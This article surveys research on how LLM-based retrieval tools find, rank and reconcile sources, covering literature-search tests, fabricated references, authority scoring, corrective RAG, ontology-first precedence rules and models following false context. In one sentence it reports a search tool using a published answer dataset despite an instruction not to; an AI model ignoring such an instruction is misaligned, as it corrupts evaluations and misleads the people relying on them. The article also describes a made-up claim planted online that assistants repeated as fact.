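Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested whether five AI tools could find the 102 articles covered by a published review. The articles all mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. The researchers then ran two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with and without a university library login. The login increased the number of articles found from 42 to 82 for Codex and from 15 to 79 for Claude Code.

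A subscription did not remove every barrier. Web of Science, a subscription database, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords and returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar searches full texts and returned 183. Some older articles exist online only as scanned images, which a text search cannot read. One publisher's older articles are free, but its website blocked automated requests from Claude Code while allowing those from Codex. The test used a single phrase, which articles often mentioned only in passing, so a search for articles mainly about a topic would probably miss fewer.

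References are also unreliable when the model writes them itself. In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five free AI platforms the abstracts of 40 articles from four leading medical journals. They asked each platform for ten key references per article, each with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), a PubMed number and a Google Scholar link. Of the 2,000 resulting references, 47.8% had no correct identifier and no match to the article or its reference list. This rate ranged from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini. Only 624 references had a correct DOI, although the researchers had asked every platform to confirm its identifiers.

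These were free versions from 2025, and the newer tools in the meteorology test had access to full search sessions. The prompt also did not include an instruction to search, so some platforms may have generated answers from training alone. The scoring gave no credit for relevance to relevant papers that the original article did not cite. The study is therefore better evidence about references that models generate than about literature indexes. A system with an index can avoid much of the problem by using ordinary code to copy the title and identifiers from the index record.

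### The open web with authority scores

Designers who want the coverage of the whole web can score sources and keep only the best. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) does this by type of source and subject. On its five-point scale, official legal sources get a 5 for legal questions, while wikis and forums get a 1 for medical ones.

Another option is to let a model judge each source. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this with five models from 2024 and 2025 that had 8 to 32 billion parameters. It compared their judgements of 10,000 web domains with PageRank, a score that rises when a site receives links from other high-scoring sites. The best model, Qwen3-32B, ranked domains from their names alone, and its ranking correlated with PageRank at 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match.

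Showing the models text from the pages often made their judgements worse. When Qwen3-32B scored a list of domains together, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63 with the text, and for the smallest Qwen model it fell from 0.67 to 0.29. Yao and colleagues suggest that the text draws attention to style and fluency, which are different from authority. They describe the effect as consistent in their abstract, but text made little difference when Qwen3-32B scored domains one at a time. It also helped with pairs of similar PageRank, raising the model's accuracy from 35.6% to 75.1% in one test.

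The team also tested whether authority scores improve answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten web pages for each, deliberately mixing sites of high and low PageRank. With all ten pages, the five models got between 50.8% and 58.3% right, little better than guessing. When each model kept only the pages from the sources it rated most authoritative, accuracy ranged from 63.3% to 76.7%. Filtering by relevance helped less and often lowered accuracy. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 45.0% when it kept the three most relevant pages, and rose to 75.0% when it kept the three most authoritative.

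These results support filtering by source, but the deliberate mix of pages probably made the benefit larger than it would be in ordinary searches. PageRank is also a rough measure of trustworthiness. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a respected specialist blog may score below a popular news site, and that some official sites score low because few other sites link to them.

In the Icelandic study, expert reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of 187 web-search answers (35%), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant, even though the system had instructions to prefer authoritative sources. Web search answered more questions than the archive, but in 287 answers it never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, so access to the open web did not lead it to some of the strongest sources available. An answer's fluency and relevance to the question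 did not predict whether its sources were sound.

Some web pages are deliberately false. Einarsson and colleagues describe a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal web page and found mainstream AI assistants repeating it as fact within a day. A whitelist would block such a page unless its author could publish on an allowed site. Authority scoring would probably rank it low, but that only helps if the search also finds a better source.

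Open search can also contaminate tests. Al Kalbani and colleagues had to discard one tool's search results because the tool had used the published dataset containing the answers, despite an instruction not to.

### Curated base first, web as fallback

A system can search the curated base first and turn to the web only if the base has no adequate answer. This could provide both trustworthy sources and broad coverage, but the system must be able to detect when the base's answer is inadequate. A search program doesn't flag this, because it returns the closest passages it has, however poor they are.

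An early and influential solution came from Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They trained a small model, the evaluator, to score how relevant each retrieved document is to the question, from −1 to 1. The highest score, m, determines what happens next, according to an upper threshold τ⁺ and a lower threshold τ⁻:

| Condition | Verdict | What the system does |
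|---|---|---|
| m > τ⁺ | Correct | Splits the documents into short strips, drops the irrelevant ones and answers from the rest |
| m < τ⁻ | Incorrect | Discards the documents, turns the question into keywords and searches the web |
| Otherwise | Ambiguous | Combines the filtered documents with web results |

On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99. The system therefore abandoned its own collection only if every document scored almost as low as possible. For the web search, Yan and colleagues preferred sites like Wikipedia to reduce the risk of bias and error.

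With a Llama 2 model, accuracy on PopQA rose from 50.5% with ordinary retrieval to 54.9%. Adding web results for every question raised accuracy to only 52.2%, so the gain did not come from the extra text alone. The evaluator judged the retrieved documents correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with at most 64.7% for ChatGPT, but the evaluator had an advantage because its training data also came from PopQA.

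#### How the judgement fails

*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) rebuilt the system with free components and examined which words drove the evaluator's scores. In nine examples, the scores depended mainly on whether names in the question also appeared in the document. The evaluator gave a low score to an accurate document about who directed *Titanic*, perhaps because film titles were rare in its training data. On a set of science questions, which contain few names to match, it labelled 88.3% of cases ambiguous. For questions about a person's religion, scores were usually high enough for a verdict of "Correct", yet only 5.0% of the answers were right.

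Better training would fix only part of this, because relevance is the wrong thing to measure. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a question about when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another mentions an award. Both are relevant, but neither contains his birth year. A router that selects for relevance could easily accept them and never try the web.

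The model that writes the answer doesn't reliably notice when the sources lack the information it needs. Chen and colleagues told 12 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and some also refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient evidence.

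Their own method, RINSE, runs three checks before any model writes an answer. The first tests whether the passages cover every part of the question, the second whether any passage offers an answer, and the third whether a small language model considers the passages sufficient when it reads them together. It combines the results as follows:

s(q, E) = Σᵣ [hᵣ(q, E) − cᵣ(|E|) − μᵣ] / σᵣ

Here q is the question, E is the set of passages and hᵣ is the raw score from check r. The term cᵣ(|E|) corrects for the number of passages, and μᵣ and σᵣ put the three checks on a common scale. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, averaged over six datasets. A frontier model did so 78.4% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Routing in practice is harder, because the router receives one set of passages at a time and needs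 a cut-off that works for every question.

Where that cut-off is set determines which mistakes the system makes. *S2G-RAG* (2026) reports a cautious judge that accepted insufficient evidence in 6.44% of cases but rejected 31.60% of adequate evidence. In a fallback system, such a judge would send to the web nearly a third of the questions that the curated base could answer. A more lenient judge would send fewer of these questions to the web, but would also keep more questions that the base cannot answer.

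Some cases do not fit a yes-or-no judgement. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines questions that the sources only partly cover, where the right response is to answer the part they cover and decline the rest. *CLADE* (2026) finds that a passage that is accurate but too general can lead a model to guess. For example, a guideline might recommend a statin without naming one, and a model that has to name the drug may pick one from memory.

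Published error rates for these judgements can also mislead. A test must include questions that the base cannot answer, as *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) does with 100 of its 1,000 questions on Bangladeshi farming documents. Many tests instead assume that the answer is missing whenever the search fails to return the document marked as correct. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) found that in 28% to 72% of such cases the search results still contained the answer, usually in another passage. The share was highest for the best search methods. These tests would mark a system down for answering such questions correctly, because they expect it to abstain.

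#### Later versions

Newer systems often search their own collection again before they give up on it. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a scientific facility's tool, which starts another search if less than half of the retrieved evidence is supported or at least three entities remain unverified. The tool broadens the question and tries up to two more rounds. *SURE-RAG* (2026) checks a draft answer against the passages and labels it supported, refuted or insufficient. This helps with routing because a refuted answer needs correcting, while an insufficient one may need another source.

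Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, measured what happens after a system falls back to web search. Their system, DrugClaw, uses 57 vetted sources to answer questions about medicines. A model scores the evidence and draft answer from 0 to 1 for coverage, completeness, source quality, consistency and usefulness. If the score is still below 0.7 after two rounds, the system searches the web. The developers did not tune the 0.7 threshold or the two-round limit.

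The web fallback ran on 23.7% of 3,772 questions. Citations matched the expected source, or a more direct one, for 20% of these questions, compared with 49% of the rest. The reference material supported 62% of the citations for fallback questions, compared with 88% for the others. The fallback questions were harder to answer from the curated sources, so the web pages are not the only possible cause of these differences. But the fallback added little accuracy where the researchers could estimate its effect. Replacing its answers with those of a simpler version without web search lowered the score on medical exam questions from 92.0% to 91.7%, and on questions about research abstracts from 69.3% to 67.8%.

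## Rules that put curated data first when sources disagree

When a tool falls back to the web, it can get two answers to the same question, one from its curated base and one from a page nobody has checked. A precedence rule such as ontology-first determines in advance which answer to use.

### The ontology-first procedure

Applying the ranking is the easy part. Before that, the program has to establish that two statements concern the same thing and cannot both be true. The whole procedure has five steps:

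1. Extract the claims. The program breaks each retrieved passage into single statements, such as "the maximum dose is 80 mg a day".
2. Map them. It matches each statement to a concept and an attribute in the ontology, converts the value to a standard unit, and notes the population, date and source.
3. Test for incompatibility. It compares claims about the same concept, attribute and population, and checks whether their values can both be true.
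4. Apply the ranking. If the values are incompatible, the claim from the higher-ranked source goes into the prompt.
5. Record the losing claim, with its source, its date and the reason it lost.

The test in step 3 needs an ontology entry to compare with. If a web page reports a drug interaction and the ontology has no entry on it, there is no conflict, and the warning should stand.

Ordinary code should run steps 3 to 5, because language models do not reliably follow instructions about which source to prefer. Free text still needs a model for the first step, but designers can limit what it does. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) combines a computer log with the notes a worker writes at the end of a shift. A model rewrites the notes as lines in fixed templates, such as "Oliver is in room 2", and a parser turns each line into a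 fact. The program flags a contradiction only if two facts cannot both be true, such as when they put one person in two rooms. It then keeps both facts, with their sources. However, if the model writes down the wrong room, the later steps will report a false conflict.

Sources rarely use the same names, so a program has to map them to common terms before it can compare their values. *Linked Data Integration with Conflicts* (Michelfeit, Knap and Nečaský, 2014) gives the example of three sources that describe Berlin under three different identifiers. Two of them also use different names for longitude. After translating these names, the program finds that one source gives 13.399 and the other 13.383. Its output lists the sources behind each final value, along with a quality score.

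### Differences of scope and date

Many apparent conflicts can be resolved without choosing one source over another. *Truth Discovery to Resolve Object Conflicts in Linked Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2015) analysed conflicting values in six datasets on subjects such as people, places and films. It attributed 43% of the conflicts to differences in format or precision, 32% to attributes that can have several values at once, 13% to outdated values and only 12% to plain errors.

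One of their examples shows how easily a difference of scope can be mistaken for a conflict. One source gives the height of the Statue of Liberty as 93 metres and another gives it as about 46 metres. Both are right, because only the larger figure includes the pedestal. A program that recorded only "height" would discard a correct value.

In medicine, sources often differ because they cover different populations. An ontology might give a maximum dose of 40 mg for adults, while another source gives 20 mg for people over 75. The populations overlap, but the lower limit may be an exception to the general one. Designers have to decide whether a general entry is meant to cover every subgroup. If they assume it is, an ontology-first rule will remove the lower limit for older patients.

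A program also needs to know when each recommendation started and stopped applying. The 2018 and 2024 obesity guidelines, for example, both correctly state what the Korean society recommended at the time. Bishop and colleagues write explicit rules for this. If the log records that a patient received a medicine, the program deletes the earlier fact that the patient needed it. A new guideline replaces an old one in the same way only if the organisation that issued the old one also issued or adopted the new one.

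Comparing the wording of claims is a poor substitute for comparing their contents. SCEPTER, the system that derives recommendations from research papers, reports a contradiction between two claims if their wording is moderately similar (a score of at least 0.5 but below 0.8) and they point in opposite directions, such as "increases" and "decreases". According to *Too much evidence, too little time*, the program treats claims with a score of 0.8 or more as duplicates, even if their directions differ. It could therefore merge two sentences that differ only in the dose and record no conflict.

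### Four rules applied to one dose

Database researchers worked on these problems long before LLMs. In *Data fusion*, Bleiholder and Naumann (2008) define the task as merging several records of the same real-world object into one consistent record. Their earlier *Conflict Handling Strategies in an Integrated Information System* classifies what a system can do about conflicts: ignore them and pass on every value, avoid them by applying one policy throughout, or resolve each one by looking at the values and their context. A strict ontology-first rule avoids conflicts, because the system uses the ontology's value whatever the other source contains.

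Michelfeit and colleagues also distinguish functions that choose one of the existing values from functions that compute a new one. Averaging the two longitudes for Berlin gives a reasonable compromise of 13.391, but averaging doses of 40 and 80 mg gives 60 mg, which neither source recommends. A dosing tool should therefore return one of the sources' doses or no dose.

Suppose a doctor asks for the maximum daily dose of drug X, an invented medicine, for adults. The tool finds three values:

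| Source | Date | Maximum daily dose |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology entry | Last checked March 2023 | 40 mg |
| Regulator's safety notice | February 2026 | 20 mg |
| Health website | Updated June 2026 | 80 mg |

The regulator lowered the limit after reports of heart problems, so the correct answer is 20 mg. Only one of four plausible rules finds it:

| Rule | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict precedence | 40 mg | The ontology always wins |
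| Recency | 80 mg | The website has the latest date |
| Majority | None | Three sources give three values |
| Precedence with a dated exception | 20 mg | The notice is newer than the last check of the entry |

Strict precedence gives twice the permitted dose, with the authority of a curated source. Recency gives the website's 80 mg, which is even worse, and the site's "updated" date may reflect only a new page layout. A majority vote produces no answer here, but 80 mg would win if the search also returned a copy of the website. In the datasets that Liu and colleagues studied, voting chose the correct value only 30% to 45% of the time, and about half of the attributes had no clearly dominant value.

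The dated exception applies only when a regulator on a fixed list has issued a notice that covers the same drug, attribute and population, is later than the last check of the entry, and is still in force. Otherwise the ontology wins. The website cannot trigger the exception, however recent it is. The date of the last check matters more than the date the entry was created, because if a curator had read the notice in March 2026 and kept 40 mg for a good reason, the entry should win.

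Truth discovery is an alternative to a fixed ranking. It assumes that reliable sources make true claims, and that a claim is more likely to be true if reliable sources make it. A program estimates each source's reliability from its claims, uses those estimates to reassess which claims are true, and repeats the process until the estimates converge. Liu and colleagues point out that this works badly for sources with few claims, since a source with only one looks either completely reliable or completely unreliable. Most of the sources in their data supplied ten conflicting values or fewer. A tool that reads a few web pages per question has the same problem, unless it builds up a record of each site over time.

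A fixed ranking avoids the problem because people judge the sources beforehand. But Liu and colleagues also warn against relying on one authority for everything. Even well-known databases are weak on some subjects, and they often disagree with one another.

### Repairs and preferred repairs

Database theory describes more exactly what it means to settle a conflict. A repair is a part of the data that contains no contradiction and is as large as possible, so that restoring any removed fact would create one. Take three facts about drug X:

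- a: the maximum daily dose is 40 mg
- b: the maximum daily dose is 80 mg
- c: patients take the drug once a day

If a drug can have only one maximum dose, a and b conflict. The repairs are {a, c} and {b, c}. The set {a} is consistent but is not a repair, because c could be added without causing a conflict. Since c appears in both repairs, a cautious program can state it without choosing between a and b.

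*Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases* (Staworko, Chomicki and Marcinkowski, 2009) adds preferences between conflicting facts, based for instance on their dates, sources or values. If the designers prefer a to b, the preferred repair is {a, c}. When the preferences settle every conflict and don't contradict one another, there is exactly one preferred repair.

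In *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases*, Bienvenu and Bourgaux (2020) apply the same ideas to data with an ontology. A simple procedure can build a preferred repair by going through the facts from highest-ranked to lowest and keeping each one unless it contradicts those already kept. Ontology-first follows this procedure, with curated entries ranked highest.

Bienvenu and Bourgaux assume that the ontology's general rules are correct and that the errors are in the data. The rule that a drug has one maximum dose belongs to the ontology, but the figure of 40 mg is data and can be wrong. The theory therefore gives no reason to treat a curated dose as infallible just because it is stored alongside an ontology.

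If the preferences leave some conflicts open, the program may still give a useful answer. In one of Bienvenu and Bourgaux's examples, an animal is a boa in one preferred repair and a rattlesnake in another, so the program can conclude that it is a snake. Similarly, a tool that could not choose between 20 and 40 mg could still warn that 80 mg is too much.

Incomplete preferences also leave room for disagreement about which repair is best. Staworko and colleagues give an example in which records conflict about who manages two departments. In one repair, Mary runs public relations for $50,000 and Ken runs IT for $60,000. In another, Mary runs IT for $40,000 and Ken runs public relations for $50,000. When two records concern the same person, the user prefers the one with the higher salary, assuming that managers do not take a pay cut when they move.

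Whether the program should reject the repair with the lower salaries depends on which of two standards from *Unambiguous Prioritized Repairing of Databases* (2016) it uses. Under the "global" standard it should, because each record removed from that repair would be replaced by a preferred record of the same person. But under the "Pareto" standard it should not, because no single new record is preferred to both of the removed ones. A complete ranking avoids this disagreement because, as *Querying Inconsistent Prioritized Data with ORBITS* (2022) notes, it leaves only one Pareto-optimal repair.

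### Preferences that contradict one another

Designers cannot rank thousands of facts by hand. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues (2025), in *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts*, let them write general rules instead. This one prefers the more recent of two conflicting facts:

Date(x₁, y₁) ∧ Date(x₂, y₂) ∧ y₂ < y₁ → pref(x₁, x₂)

Given two dated facts, the program prefers the later one. Rules can also draw on knowledge of the field. If a university's records list someone as both an associate and a full professor, another rule keeps the full professorship, because associate professors get promoted to full professors.

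Sensible rules can contradict one another when designers combine them. Suppose the designers of the dosing tool prefer newer facts, and also prefer the ontology and regulators' notices to websites. If a website is newer than a notice, and the notice is newer than the ontology, they should prefer the website to the notice and the notice to the ontology based on date, but the ontology to the website based on trust. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy them all.

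Bienvenu and colleagues prove that, for their full rule language, no program can always tell in advance whether a set of rules might produce a cycle. They therefore let designers assign rules to levels of importance, and they describe four efficient methods for removing any cycles that appear.

The choice of method would change the answer about drug X. If trust ranks above date, all four methods reject the website. But three of them also drop the preference for the notice over the ontology, because it is part of a cycle, so they don't settle whether the answer is 20 or 40 mg. The fourth, which the paper calls "grounded", first rules out preferences that contradict the trust rule. That breaks the cycle, so the preference for the notice remains and the answer is 20 mg.

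Designers can avoid the cycle by writing the dated exception as a single rule that covers both trust and date. Bienvenu and colleagues warn that such rules become hard to write and understand as criteria are added. But a single rule is still manageable with three kinds of source.

### When precedence pays

A curated source can be right most of the time and still be wrong in most disagreements. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The curated source is right with probability p and the web with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the curated source is right is p(1 − q), and the probability that only the web is right is q(1 − p). Therefore:

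P(curated source right, given a disagreement) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

If the curated source is right on 95% of questions (p = 0.95) and the web on 80% (q = 0.80), they disagree on 230 of every 1,000 questions. The curated source is right on 190 of these and the web on 40, so putting the curated source first gives the right answer in 83% of disagreements. If stale entries lower p to 0.75, the sources disagree on 350 questions and the curated source is right on only 150 of them, or 43%, so the tool would do better to follow the web.

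The result is above one half whenever p is greater than q. Precedence therefore helps as long as the curated source is even slightly more accurate than the web. The relevant accuracy is for the kind of question being asked, because a base that is excellent on anatomy may be poor on recent drug warnings.

A fairly small share of outdated entries can reverse the result. Suppose that current entries are right 95% of the time, outdated entries are always wrong, and the web is right 80% of the time. Putting the base first then stops improving accuracy once about 16% of its entries are outdated. An estimated 20% or so of guideline recommendations become outdated within three years. At that rate, the base's accuracy would fall to 76%, and it would be right in only 44% of disagreements. This calculation is pessimistic because an outdated recommendation can still be right for many patients, web pages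 also go out of date, and 80% is a generous estimate for unfiltered web search. Even so, a base that nobody has checked for three years should not automatically take precedence.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the two sources can give different wrong answers. If their wrong answers never match, then with the original accuracies of 0.95 for the curated source and 0.80 for the web, the curated source is right in 79% of disagreements, the web is right in 17%, and neither is right in 4%.

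The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because many websites copy guidelines, including their mistakes. In the two-answer case, independence implies that both sources are wrong on 10 of 1,000 questions. If copying raised that to 40, with the same overall accuracies, the curated source would be right in 160 of 170 disagreements, or 94%. This would strengthen the case for precedence, but agreement would be weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because both sources would be wrong in 40 of 830 agreements, compared with 10 of 770 under independence.

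### Showing both sides

A precedence rule cannot settle a conflict between two sources of equal rank. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a tool for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), a condition on which major guidelines disagree. In its 2021 guideline, NICE rejects cognitive behavioural therapy as a primary treatment, while the German institute IQWiG reports a short-term benefit. The two bodies interpreted the same trial differently. Both documents are in the tool's curated base, so putting curated data first does not resolve the disagreement.

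ARCagent instead has a registry of four known conflicts, on exercise therapy, behavioural therapy, diagnostic criteria and the name of the disease. If a question contains one of the listed phrases and the retrieved guidelines disagree, the program instructs the model to present both positions and name their sources. If the question contains no listed phrase, the program moves passages marked as conflicting down the ranking, so unexpected wording can make a disagreement harder to find than it would be without the registry.

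Chen tested the system on 1,200 questions. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the answers by how many expected points they covered. Three medical graduate students also rated a sample of 50 question-answer pairs.

| System | All questions, LLM judge | Conflict questions, LLM judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 alone | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.1 |
| Retrieval-first variant | 89.3 | 86.2 | 89.5 |
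| ARCagent, also using Grok-4.20 | 95.3 | 92.5 | 93.6 |

The automated judge scored ARCagent 6.3 points higher than its retrieval-first variant on conflict questions. But the full system also ranked passages differently, so the registry may account for only part of the gain. The human raters scored ARCagent slightly below the model it was built on. The paper's case study is also unconvincing. Chen writes that Grok treated graded exercise as an established therapy, but the answer printed in the paper cites NICE and says that major guidelines do not recommend it. The answer did omit the German position, which is a smaller failing.

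Bishop and colleagues provide some evidence that keeping conflicting facts separate reduces errors. They had 13 students play a game loosely based on hospital work and then write handover notes for a successor. Their program combined each set of notes with the game's log, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote a report from the result. When the same model received the notes and the log directly, its reports contained substantially more misinformation. The researchers estimated that both kinds of report were about equally useful, but no successor used them. The comparison tested the whole process of structuring and reconciling facts, so it does not show how much the handling of conflicts contributed.

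### Weighing arguments and evidence

Another approach is to add up the arguments for and against each option. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, applied it to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Their system, ArgEval, has an LLM read four guidelines and list arguments for and against each treatment. The LLM gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1 and states which patients it applies to. For each patient, ArgEval removes the arguments that don't apply and calculates a score for the treatment.

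Arguments on the same side, with strengths v₁ to vₙ, have a combined strength of:

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

Let S be the combined strength of the supporting arguments, A that of the opposing arguments, and v₀ the treatment's starting score. If A is larger, the score falls to v₀ − v₀(A − S). Otherwise it rises to v₀ + (1 − v₀)(S − A).

With this method, repeated copies of one source can outweigh a regulator, which cannot happen under a precedence rule. Suppose the claim that the maximum dose of drug X is 80 mg starts with a score of 0.5. The regulator's notice opposes the claim with a strength of 0.8 and the website supports it with a strength of 0.3, so the score falls to 0.25. If the search returns five copies of the website and the program counts each one, their combined strength is 0.83 and the score rises to 0.52. For much the same reason, SCEPTER merges near-identical claims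 before it selects the strongest ones and measures how far the evidence agrees.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients and nine treatments, using two small open models from 2025. The best version matched the reference labels in 88.2% of cases, and other settings scored as low as 44.3%. The same two models scored 87.8% and 86.3% when given the guideline text and asked to rate each treatment directly. The scoring was lenient because a score in the middle could match more than one label: "recommended" covered 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" 0 to 0.5. Argumentation showed no clear gain in accuracy over direct rating, although it gave reasons that a doctor could inspect and change.

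Bienvenu and Bourgaux connect precedence to argumentation theory by proving that Pareto-optimal repairs correspond exactly to stable extensions. A stable extension is a set of arguments that do not attack one another but together defeat every argument outside the set.

SCEPTER weighs claims by the type of study behind them. A model first scores how sound a study appears from its abstract. The program then multiplies that score by 1.00 for a meta-analysis, 0.90 for a randomised trial, 0.70 for a cohort study and 0.25 for expert opinion. A trial with a score of 0.60 ends up at 0.54, while a confidently written expert opinion with a score of 0.95 ends up at 0.24. When studies contradict each other, the system reports the contradiction, including the weaker side.

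This suits research questions that have no settled answer better than it suits dose limits, because the scale has no category for a regulator's notice. The notice would count as unclassified, with a weight of 0.60, or as expert opinion. Either way, it would carry less weight than a cohort study, perhaps one of the older studies the regulator meant to correct.

### The missing test

None of these studies compared ontology-first with another rule for settling conflicts while keeping the model, questions and sources the same. Such a test would need some out-of-date curated entries, because favoring curated data can't give worse results if that data is always right. The ARCagent study tested displaying both sides, and Bishop and colleagues tested structuring facts. Medi-Gemma's developers instruct the model in their wound-care prototype to put the latest patient record first, but they report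 no accuracy figures. The case for ontology-first in LLM tools therefore rests on theory and the assumed accuracy of the sources, without a measured benefit.

### From a logged conflict to a corrected entry

Recording the rejected claim is useful because it may be right. For drug X, the log would include the ontology's dose (40 mg), the dose in a regulator's notice (20 mg) and the fact that the notice is newer. A curator can then read the notice, change the entry and record the notice as its source. The curator should keep the old value with an end date so that someone can explain later why the tool recommended 40 mg in 2025. Until the curator corrects the entry, a tool that always follows the ontology would give the outdated dose to every doctor who asked.

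*Ask the Curator* (Massari and Peroni, 2026) demonstrates the process with HERITRACE, a program for editing linked data. PubMed gives the same DOI to two unrelated articles, one on a vaccine and one on pneumonia in children. Crossref, a registry of DOIs, assigns it only to the vaccine article. The curator starts with two records of the vaccine article and one of the pneumonia article, correctly merges the two vaccine records, then mistakenly merges the pneumonia record with them, although its title, authors and date all differ.

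HERITRACE stores every earlier version, so the curator can undo the second merge and keep the first. But the pneumonia record still has the wrong DOI, and the program would keep suggesting the same merge. The curator checks Crossref and removes the DOI from that record, and the program logs the change with Crossref as its source. A tool that only overrides a wrong entry when someone asks a question leaves the error in place, just as undoing the merge alone would. The demonstration is a staged example with one curator, so it does not show how well the process works with hundreds of conflicts waiting.

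One correction can improve many answers. After ArgEval ranked two unsuitable treatments too high for one patient, Dejl and colleagues adjusted the strengths of some arguments and clarified two descriptions of patient characteristics. Agreement with the reference labels across all 360 patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, though they had deliberately chosen a version with room for improvement. A mistaken correction would have spread just as widely, so changes to a shared base need a second check before they reach users.

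Curators can also use the log to check whether the precedence rule is working. If they investigate a random sample of 100 conflicts and find that the base was right in 83, the rule is working, though the 83% estimate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the base was right in only 43, the designers should suspend the rule for that type of entry until someone has updated those entries. The program records no conflict when the base and the web share an error, so curators can find shared errors only by checking entries that nobody has disputed.

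## How language models treat conflicting sources on their own

Extracting, mapping and comparing claims takes a lot of programming, so developers may instead put all the retrieved text into the prompt and let the model choose, perhaps adding a sentence about which source to prefer. The model then has to handle two kinds of conflict. Two retrieved documents can disagree, as the regulator's notice and the website do about drug X. A document can also contradict what the model learned in training. The prompt then contains only one answer, so a program that compares retrieved claims with one another won't detect the conflict.

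### When a document contradicts the model's memory

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one that contained an altered answer. For 249 questions about drug doses, the documents were pages from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians, with the correct dose multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10.

One test question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the original page lists as 30 mg. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to match the document when the document listed 30 or 45 mg, but stayed with 20 mg when the document listed 3, 12 or 300 mg. Across the whole test, models followed a document less often the further its value was from their own answer. This offers some protection against a misplaced decimal point, but little against an outdated dose, which usually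 looks plausible.

Wu and colleagues call it context bias when a model follows a wrong document although its own answer was right, and prior bias when it keeps a wrong answer although the document is right. GPT-4o showed context bias in 60.8% of the cases where only its own answer was right, and prior bias in 4.1% of the cases where only the document was right. For Claude Opus, the figures were 31.3% and 4.2%. Both models made good use of correct documents, but GPT-4o followed wrong ones about twice as often as Claude Opus.

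The models also followed documents less often when they had given their first answer a high probability. Wu and colleagues used this pattern to build a correction that runs outside the model. It compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, and keeps the answer whose confidence ranks higher. The correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but also made it reject correct documents about four times as often.

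Newer models can follow a false statement even more often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) placed one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, with no instruction about how to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models answered first and then received the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In that setting, all five models tested kept their answers more often when the subject was well known. The study's rates include questions the model had first answered wrongly, so they are not directly comparable with those from *ClashEval*.

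*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are harder to persuade about changing or disputed facts, and that this predicts resistance better than popularity does. If the same holds for medicine, models may resist documents most often on the subjects where they most need updating. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found no such effect, but most of the questions were about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

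### Asking the model to check

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested the precaution of telling a model to check the document first, using 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, a model wrote one passage supporting the correct answer, one supporting a false answer and one containing neither answer. In the baseline prompt, Lai and Huang told the tested model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct. In another prompt, "Verify", they told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then to answer from it or abstain.

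| Model and events | Adopted the false answer, baseline → Verify | Correct with a true passage, baseline → Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, before training cutoff | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini, before training cutoff | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1, after training cutoff | 92.0% → 91.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |
| o4-mini, after training cutoff | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |

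For events before the cutoff, the checking prompt made both models perform worse with both false and true passages. With true passages, nearly all the correct answers GPT-5.1 lost became abstentions. The prompt combined a check with a rule that the passage takes priority, and the rule seems to have caused most of the decline. On 902 questions about later events, a prompt that gave the passage priority without a check raised the rate at which models adopted false answers to about 97% in all five models tested. Adding the check lowered that rate by 2 to 18 percentage points. The passages were fluent and named no source, so the models could check little except relevance and consistency.

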